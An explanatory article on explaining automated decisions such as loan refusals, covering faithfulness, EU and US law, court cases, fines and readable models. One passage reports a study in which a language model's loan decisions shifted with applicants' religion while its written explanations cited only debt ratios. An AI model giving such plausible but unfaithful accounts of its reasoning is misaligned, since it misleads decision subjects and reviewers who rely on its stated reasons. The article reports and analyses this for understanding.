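# Generating and validating explanations for automated decisions, and when a decision must be halted for lack of one

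## What an explanation of an automated decision is and what it is for

An automated decision is a decision about a person (the decision subject) that a model's output settles or largely determines. Banks make such decisions when they score loan applications, insurers when they process claims, and online platforms when they suspend accounts. An explanation is a statement of why the model gave its output in a particular case.

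That statement is harder to produce for some models than for others. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) separates models that a trained person can read from "black boxes". Logistic regression is readable because a formula turns age, income and debts into a score. A large neural network is a black box because its many layers of calculation are too difficult to follow. For black boxes, engineers compute a post-hoc explanation, which is one worked out after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable. The research field that supplies these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI.

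Companies that cannot explain an automated decision may be fined. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had used an algorithm alone to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit. According to the authority's press release, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the customers asked for reasons and the company did not meet its duty to inform them. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, adds that the company's answers were so general that the applicants could not understand why they had been refused.

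### From a score to a decision

Most models of this sort output a score rather than a decision. The score might be an estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay), and the lender chooses a threshold that turns it into a yes or a no. Choosing the threshold involves a separate business judgement, so refusing credit is different from predicting default. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a lender that extends credit to someone with a relatively high probability of default because the interest rate is high.

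In an invented example, a loan applicant has four adverse factors: a short credit history, high card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use), a past delinquency (a missed or late payment) and many recent inquiries (checks of the credit file by other lenders). The score is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A score of 0 means default and repayment are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. The lender compares the applicant with a reference case, an approved applicant with none of the four factors.

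| | Change in score | Running score | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved reference case | | −6 | 0.25% |
| Short history and high utilisation, only if both occur | +4 | −2 | 12% |
| Past delinquency | +3 | 1 | 73% |
| Many recent inquiries | +2.5 | 3.5 | 97% |

The lender refuses any application that scores above 0, so it refuses this one. Neither a short history nor high utilisation adds anything to the score on its own. The three increments come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026); the −6 and the threshold are additions for illustration. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would set the threshold lower. To refuse everyone with more than a 10% risk of default, it would set the threshold at about −2.2.

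Because of the threshold, explaining the score and explaining the refusal are separate tasks. The delinquency accounts for 3 of the 9.5 points between the reference case and the applicant, but removing it only lowers the score to 0.5, and the lender still refuses. If the threshold were 1, with everything else unchanged, removing the delinquency would lead to approval. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general point that an input can weigh heavily in a prediction and have no effect on the resulting decision.

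An explanation of one case also differs from a description of the whole system. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) uses baking to illustrate the difference.

An explanation can set out general rules, as a recipe does for baking a cake, but someone who asks about a decision usually wants the reasons for that particular outcome. The paper lists questions that an explanation of a particular outcome should help answer: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes.

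Suppose a second applicant in the loan model example has the same short history, delinquency and inquiries, but low card utilisation. That applicant scores −0.5 and gets the loan. The lender could truthfully tell both applicants that it considers the length of the credit history, but neither would learn that the short history counted against only one of them. In a similar example from Górski, a model gives half of its weight to income overall, but credit history decides a particular case. General descriptions are still useful because they let people know beforehand what will count. HmbBfDI expected the card company to provide the criteria when it collected the data and, on request, the factors that had been decisive for the individual.

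### Explanation and rationale

A rationale states why a decision is justified under the rules that govern it, and the decision-maker is accountable for that rationale. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes much the same distinction between explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, and justification, which adds why the decision is right and just. In the loan case, "the delinquency raised the score by 3 points" is part of the explanation. A rationale would cite the lender's credit policy, establish that the late payment happened, and argue from both that the lender should not make this loan.

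Górski thinks that consumers need the rationale for a decision more than an account of how the system reached it. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the grounds that support the result). People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not a record of neural activity or passing thoughts. In his view, a bank's customer should expect the same. He argues that the weights and formulas from an XAI tool mostly help developers who want to improve the model.

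The comparison with judges is weak in one respect, because stated reasons can conceal the real ones. Shanklin and colleagues note that the US Congress meant refusal notices to discourage discrimination by forcing creditors to state the basis of their decisions. That purpose fails if a creditor can give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic, such as race. A well-argued rationale is thus poor evidence of what the model did. Even an accurate explanation cannot establish that the decision was right, since it may report that the model relied on something irrelevant. Górski reads the right to explanation broadly enough to include technical explanations along with a legal justification, so despite his title he does not want to abolish them.

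### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on the case. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflated the two, and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If the lender told the loan applicant that their income was too low, most people would believe it, even though income played no part in the decision. The applicant might well find the true explanation odd, which is that a short history counted only because utilisation was also high.

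Language models are a harder case because they can write fluent explanations of their own output, called self-explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven language models by having them approve or reject synthetic loan applications and write out their reasoning. The study compared two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, looking for pairs in which the decision flipped. In one such pair, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other, though they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Neither self-explanation cited religion. Both discussed the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical in the two applications, but the rejection treated it as an insurmountable concern and the approval treated it as a concern that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed.

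A single flipped decision could be chance, since the model answered each version only once. The stronger evidence is that, over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small for any one applicant, and most applications would have had the same outcome either way. But a loan officer who read one of these explanations alone would have seen an ordinary argument about debt and income and had no reason to question it.

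Testing an explanation's faithfulness therefore requires comparing it with the model's behaviour, not just reading it carefully. Researchers do this with indirect measures that can give conflicting results, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Who reads an explanation

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists four audiences for explanations: data scientists, a system's human operators, the people it affects, and the regulators, judges or auditors who evaluate it afterwards. Data scientists mainly want to improve the model. The readers who matter for an individual decision are the decision subject, the reviewer (a person with the power to confirm, change or stop the decision) and the auditor (anyone who examines decisions after the fact).

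The decision subject may want to correct an error. If a card company has reported too low a credit limit, the loan applicant's utilisation will look too high, but the applicant has no reason to check the limit until they learn that utilisation affected the decision. Other applicants accept the data and want to change the outcome, for example by paying down a card before they apply again. Others want to contest the decision, and a factor they cannot change may be the most useful one for them to know. Górski gives the example of age. An applicant cannot become younger but can cite the model's use of age as an argument in court.

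A reviewer needs more detail because they have to judge whether the decision should stand. For the loan, the reviewer needs to know that short history and high utilisation acted jointly, so correcting either one removes all 4 points. The reviewer also needs access to the underlying records and the lender's policy. Without an explanation, reviewers may simply rely on their own opinion. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a 2019 field study of a radiology department where AI systems slowed the doctors down. The systems' recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' judgement, and the doctors, who had no way to understand the systems, often relied on their own diagnoses.

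Auditors check whether a decision was lawful and appropriate, often months later and across many cases. To recompute the loan explanation, an auditor would need the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, the model version, the threshold and the reference case. Even good access to information may not be enough. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) treats legal representatives as a separate group of readers. It describes public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it, partly because they could not easily learn how its makers had developed it and how others used it.

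One explanation will rarely serve all of these people. Mansi and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to the decision-makers who use the system, but much less incentive to make them useful to decision subjects, who might use them to fight the decision. Lawyers also have trouble with explanations made for engineers. Górski reports that when researchers showed lawyers passages of text and marked the fragments that had most influenced a classification, the lawyers were unsure what to make of the markings.

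### From draft to release or hold

Work on a single decision begins with a draft explanation. The draft may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, or a language model's self-explanation. A lender typically selects the principal reasons from an attribution. These are the few factors it gives the applicant as grounds for the refusal.

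The lender then tests whether the draft is faithful, whether the intended reader can use it, and whether it is stable, meaning that it changes little when someone recomputes it or when the case changes slightly. The lender applies a halting rule to the results, which it should set before seeing them. If the draft passes, the lender releases the decision together with the explanation. If the draft fails for a reason that a better calculation might fix, such as an attribution estimated from too few samples, the lender recomputes the explanation and tests it again.

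There needs to be a limit on how many times a lender can recompute an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work on legal settings that found the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations can let providers choose ones that are hard to contest. A lender that can keep recomputing an explanation until one passes has the same opportunity, even if it means no harm.

When no available explanation has passed the required checks, the lender holds the decision, which means that it stops the refusal before it takes effect and passes the case to a loan officer. The officer has to decide the application and write the rationale, not guess why the model refused. An officer who accepted the score of 3.5 and wrote reasons to fit it would produce a plausible text, but nothing would show that it matched how the model reached the score. Górski compares a bank that relies on an outside credit score to a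 court that hears an expert. Courts rarely depart from the expert's opinion in practice, but a court cannot justify its judgment just by stating that an expert has decided the matter. In the loan case, the officer would check the card balance and the credit file, ask the applicant about the late payment, apply the lender's policy, and sign a refusal or an approval on those grounds.

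## Finding out what the law requires

The lender in the loan example does not yet know whether the law lets it refuse an application without an explanation. That depends on where the applicant lives, the kind of decision and how much a person contributed to it. Three European Union laws can apply to the same refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data in general, the Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer lending, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. In the United States, creditors must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B.

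| Law | Decisions covered | What the decision subject can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, human intervention, a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing | A clear and comprehensible explanation, and a review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026 |
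| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulation B | Credit refusals and other adverse actions, with or without a model | The specific principal reasons | 1970s |

Because of the word "solely" in the first row, Article 22 no longer applies if a loan officer takes a real part in the decision. The other three laws have no such limit. A lender that passes an unexplained refusal to an officer will still have to explain the score if the officer relies on it. An officer's signature alone does not exempt the decision from Article 22. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, finds that human review does not count where it amounts to rubber-stamping, with no criteria for interpreting the output and no authority to depart from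 it.

### The GDPR

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may not subject a person to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

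Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. Mike reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the question in December 2023. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A lender therefore needs one of the exceptions before it switches the system on, even if no applicant objects.

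The SCHUFA ruling also widened the range of organisations that count as making automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score when it makes or ends a contract. If a credit bureau had calculated the 3.5 in the loan example and the lender had only applied its threshold, the bureau would have its own duty to explain the score to the applicant.

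The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough.

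CK's information also appeared to be wrong. It showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A Vienna court appointed an expert to help work out what the company should disclose. The expert's demanding list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

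The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned from the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is mainly to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do either effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The Court also held that the complexity of the calculation does not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain.

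The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that low card utilisation would have led to approval, but that having no late payment would not have been enough by itself.

The company had to describe what it "actually applied", so its explanation had to be faithful. If the favourable result CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, the company had to explain the difference. But CK gained no way to test the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify that the decision rested on it, and the Court of Justice answered without imposing that requirement.

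A regulator or judge may be better able to check. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Franke (2025) suggests a more permanent arrangement for credit scoring, with an intermediary institution between consumers and scoring companies.

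The judgment does not exempt models that nobody can explain. An organisation that uses such a model breaches Article 15 once a decision subject asks for an explanation and does not get it. It would also struggle to offer a real chance to contest the decision, which is a condition of the contract and consent exceptions. Data protection authorities can respond with a fine or an order to stop the processing, but the GDPR does not automatically cancel the decision.

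### How regulators apply these rules

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation in April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. The draft is not binding, but it is much more specific than what the Court has said. PPC Land (2026) reports that the AP distinguishes between a general explanation, which an organisation must always make available and usually gives before any decision, and a specific one that a person can request afterwards. The organisation has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the case is complex and it announces the delay within the first month.

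The Swedish authority had already shown how much detail it expects companies to give people before a decision. Mike describes its March 2022 fine against the bank Klarna. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial information, but the authority also wanted the notice to state which circumstances always lead to a refusal.

The AP's specific explanation must cover the personal data that counted in the decision, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and the relationship between the data and the outcome. To keep the explanation as concise as the Court of Justice requires, the AP proposes presenting it in layers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the person would first see a short overview with the decision, its consequences, their rights and the most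 relevant data, and could click through to the rest. The AP also wants plain and definite wording. It cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear, and it rejects a notice that gives a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" as the reason for refusing a loan.

A specific explanation can reveal what a general one would hide. The AP gives the example of a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

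The draft is strictest about models that are hard to interpret. PPC Land reports that the AP considers feature attributions and counterfactual explanations useful but warns that organisations may have to supplement them. For opaque models, which are typically non-linear and have many inputs, the AP does not think a sufficient technique exists yet. An organisation that wants to use such a model must determine before deployment whether it can meet its duty to explain. The AP also does not accept a language model's explanation of its own output. For example, a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9 has described the answer but not the system that produced it.

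The United Kingdom, by contrast, has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone without fitting one of the three exceptions. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still inform people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance on the new rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026.

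### Consumer credit and high-risk AI in the EU

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has also required EU lenders to provide human intervention on request when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

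The directive protects the loan applicant more strongly than the GDPR does, because it applies even if an officer made the final decision and it adds a review. A lender that cannot explain its score must at least look at the case again, but the directive does not oblige it to approve the loan. Penalties depend on the national laws that put the directive into effect.

No Court of Justice ruling yet defines a "clear and comprehensible" explanation under the new directive. Górski argues that the directive's wording is so similar to the GDPR's that the GDPR is an important guide to what the explanation should contain, but notes that not everyone agrees. If he is right, a lender that follows the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment will already meet much of the directive's requirement for explanations.

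Article 86 of the AI Act applies to most high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. A person can demand an explanation from the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) if a decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the main elements is closer to giving a rationale for the decision than to describing how the model works.

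The EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, Article 86 may add little for borrowers, because it operates only where other EU law does not provide the same right. It is likely to matter more in fields such as hiring, where a person often makes the final decision after looking at a model's output and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. The article does not specify what happens to a decision that the deployer cannot explain.

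### Credit decisions in the United States

US creditors that refuse an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. This deadline limits how long a lender can hold a decision while it looks for an explanation.

A creditor cannot just tell the applicant that they failed to reach the required score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the text and purposes of the law that the stated reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. The official commentary on Regulation B puts faithfulness before plausibility by requiring the creditor to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

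In other respects the US duty is lighter than the European one. According to the commentary, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against them. The lender in the loan example could list the applicant's four adverse factors without mentioning that two of them counted only in combination. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, such a list would probably not be enough.

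In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, told creditors that they could not use a complex algorithm if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned them not to pick the nearest item from its sample list of reasons when that item did not reflect the real reason. If a creditor cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped and what they bought, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

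The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In April 2026 it issued a rule that narrowed other parts of Regulation B, including liability for lending policies that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The rule left in force the duty to give specific principal reasons.

Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duty to state accurate reasons, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. If a creditor's model refuses an application and nobody can determine why, the creditor still cannot send an accurate notice about that refusal. It can approve the loan, or have a person decide the application on grounds that the person can state. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's explicit conclusion that creditors may not use such a model, so a creditor now has more room to argue that an approximate explanation is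 accurate enough.

### Whether current methods can meet these demands

Legal scholars and computer scientists who have compared existing explanation methods with the law mostly find that the methods do not fully meet its requirements. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety, liability and fiduciary duties (the duties of people who manage the affairs of others). Each area requires different properties, so an explanation that satisfies one may fail another. The paper finds that current methods do not fully satisfy the requirements of any area. It singles out two weaknesses, the correctness (faithfulness) of the explanations and the lack of good estimates of how much confidence to place in them. Without such estimates, a lender cannot easily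 tell which of its explanations are wrong.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts examined explanations from current methods and discussed them in light of the GDPR. They found problems with how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they would help people exercise their rights. The results were mixed, and the researchers could not state that any one method complied. These are expert opinions, not court rulings, but the experts tied compliance to whether an explanation helps people use their rights, as the Court of Justice did in CK's case.

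The Court itself suggests stating how different data would have changed the result, but it is less clear whether this achieves that purpose. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that such counterfactuals and other standard explanations can reveal errors in how a model treats similar cases, but do not give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision at hand. The loan applicant who learns that lower utilisation would have led to approval knows how to get a different result next time, but not whether the lender was wrong to refuse them this time. The paper argues that EU law already gives people some rights to the stronger evidence they would need to show that a decision was wrong.

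*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that legal explanations do not always have to be tailored to the individual reader and may address an average customer or patient. A lender can therefore write an explanation that a typical borrower would understand, provided that it gives the facts of the actual borrower's case.

### Laws that forbid the system

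Given these shortcomings, some organisations will have an unexplained decision, and the legal effects vary widely. The strictest rule would forbid decisions by any system that cannot supply explanations. France comes closest to such a rule, for its public administration.

In 2018 French senators challenged a law that allowed public authorities to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They objected that some algorithms revise their own rules, so the administration would not know which rules it had applied. *Décision n° 2018-765 DC*, from France's constitutional court (the Conseil constitutionnel), upheld the law but set conditions. The authority must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore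 cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

An authority could still use machine learning under this ruling if it trained a model, checked it, froze it and approved each later version. It would also have to explain individual cases in detail, which may be the harder condition to meet. The ruling excludes algorithms that process sensitive data, and it bars officials who hear an administrative appeal from relying on the algorithm alone.

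French law also treats secrecy more severely than the GDPR does. The Conseil constitutionnel held that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. Under the GDPR, a court would weigh the secret against the person's interest in seeing the information. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists the publication of source code among French authorities' other disclosure duties. It also reports that these authorities use algorithms to calculate family allowances, determine unemployment benefits and allocate university places, so the rules may affect many people.

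The French ruling does not cover private lenders. The CFPB's 2022 circular would have had a similar effect on US lenders, since it told them not to use a model whose refusals they could not explain accurately. It also applied to decisions in which a person took part, so it was broader than the French rule in that respect.

### Laws that let a court annul the decision

Elsewhere an authority may use the system, but the people it affects can ask a court to annul an unexplained decision. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, did this in April 2019 in a case about a national school reform known as the *Buona Scuola*. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and some were sent far from the places they had asked for and could not find out why. The court held that when an algorithm makes administrative decisions, the people affected must be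 able to understand it and a judge must be able to review it fully. It annulled the assignments because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had made them, which the court treated as a defect in its own right.

The teachers therefore did not have to prove that the algorithm had made a mistake, which would have been very difficult without knowing how it worked. Annulment is still a limited remedy, because it removes the decision without guaranteeing the person the post they wanted, and it helps only people who can afford to go to court.

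EU institutions face a similar risk, because the EU treaties require them to give reasons for their legal acts and the EU courts can annul an act that lacks adequate reasons. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines how this duty applies when an institution uses AI to inform its decisions. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, fills the gaps.

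### Laws that require a person or a prepared explanation

Another approach is to decide in advance which decisions need a person and what the organisation must be able to explain. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does this. Its 2025 version binds federal departments but not banks. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire about its possible effects, which places the system in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must give a meaningful explanation whenever it denies someone a benefit or service. The explanation covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the principal factors behind the decision.

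If a Canadian department applied these rules to a decision like the loan refusal at a high impact level, a person would decide the case whether or not an explanation of the score was available, because the directive bases human involvement on the level of impact. This protects the decision subject before any harm occurs, but it also takes up staff time on cases where the score could have been explained well.

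The AP sets no such levels in its draft, but it also asks organisations to prepare. Hogan Lovells describes three phases: choosing explanation techniques that suit the model, planning how staff will communicate the results, and regularly evaluating the process with feedback from those involved. An organisation that follows them should find out whether a model is unsuitable before refusing anyone.

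### Laws that penalise afterwards

In many cases the decision takes effect and the organisation faces a penalty later, as when Hamburg fined the credit card company. In August 2026 the AP imposed a much larger penalty on the ride-hailing company Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, gives the amount as €824,990,000. CNIL had received the original complaint from a human rights association in 2020, but the AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

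Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The AP found that Uber had neither informed the drivers properly nor provided adequate human review. CNIL adds that these deactivations counted as automated decisions because no person took part in them, and that drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money on the platform.

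The case was about missing human review and poor information, not a model that nobody could explain. It also shows how slowly this kind of protection works. The fine came six years after the complaint and up to eight years after the first deactivations in the period, and it may still be overturned. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that Uber has appealed and that three earlier Dutch fines against the company remain unresolved. Even if the fine is upheld, it will not compensate the drivers for lost income, which they would have to claim separately.

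## Choosing a model whose decisions can be explained

The lender's choice of model largely determines how hard its decisions are to explain. It can use a model people can read directly, such as a scorecard, a short list of rules, a shallow decision tree or an additive model. Or it can use a more complex model, such as a neural network or a combination of hundreds of trees, and compute post-hoc explanations.

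Readable models can be very small. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a scorecard for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items, including one point for two or more prior arrests and minus one point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk. The paper also gives three rules that predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Readers can see that the rules use age and sex, and can object to that.

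A decision tree reaches each decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions needed for any one case. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight endpoints, so it fits on a page.

### Exact explanations from an additive model

An additive model has a separate term for each input and adds the terms to get the score. A term can be a curve of any shape, so the risk might rise steeply with card utilisation up to 50% and then level off. The terms explain the score exactly. If a lender's model adds 3 points for a delinquency and 2.5 for many inquiries, the lender can report those numbers without approximation.

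A purely additive model can't reproduce one part of the loan example, where short history and high utilisation add 4 points together but nothing separately. If all combinations of the four factors are equally common, the additive model that best fits the scores by least squares gives each of these two factors 2 points and lowers the starting score from −6 to −7. The applicant would then score 2.5 and still be refused. But the second applicant, who has low utilisation and got the loan with a score of −0.5, would score 0.5 and also be refused. The lender could explain that refusal exactly, but it would be wrong by the original model's standard.

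The lender can fix this by adding a joint term for history and utilisation. The explanation would then list 4 points against the pair. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, can include such terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an earlier study underrated EBMs because it allowed them no joint terms. A joint term for two inputs is easy to display as a grid, but a model with dozens of them is not easy to read.

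### The arguments for readable and complex models

Rudin argues that organisations should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. She thinks one usually does when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions by much more. FICO asked entrants in its 2018 credit-scoring competition for a black box with explanations, but an additive model won one of the prizes, and readable models performed as well as black boxes on the data.

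Rudin's theoretical reason is that many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a conjecture, so a lender still has to search for such a model using its own data.

She also argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, the lender could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. This objection is strong against explanations that approximate the model with a simpler one, but weaker against a counterfactual explanation, because the lender can check the stated change by running the model.

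Complex models can also make errors because staff enter the inputs incorrectly. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. Her three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

The main argument for complex models is that they are sometimes more accurate. Accuracy protects applicants too, since a lender with a more accurate model refuses fewer people who would have repaid. Complex models are also often easier to build. Rudin acknowledges that readable models can require more computation and expertise, and that companies may lose income if they cannot keep a model secret. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long to run as an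 ordinary tree algorithm, for similar accuracy. The extra time matters little to a lender that trains a model a few times a year.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well readable models performed on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, and it would give a regulator the figure it needs to judge whether a black box's extra accuracy is worth having.

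### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Choosing an explainable model loses little accuracy on credit data. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of models for tabular data, includes several credit datasets, and the table below gives results for two of them. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

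| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default among 30,000 credit card clients (AUC, higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Credit risk of 1,000 applicants (AUC, higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (error, lower is better) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

On the credit card data, the best complex model would rank only four more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 than the EBM. Moving from a linear model to an EBM gains about ten times as much. On the smaller credit dataset, the difference between the EBM and the best model is well within the variation between test runs. The EBM does much worse on the wing data, where its error is 80% higher than the best model's.

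*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a similarly small gap between an EBM, with an AUC of 0.843, and the best complex model, with 0.844. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the complex model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

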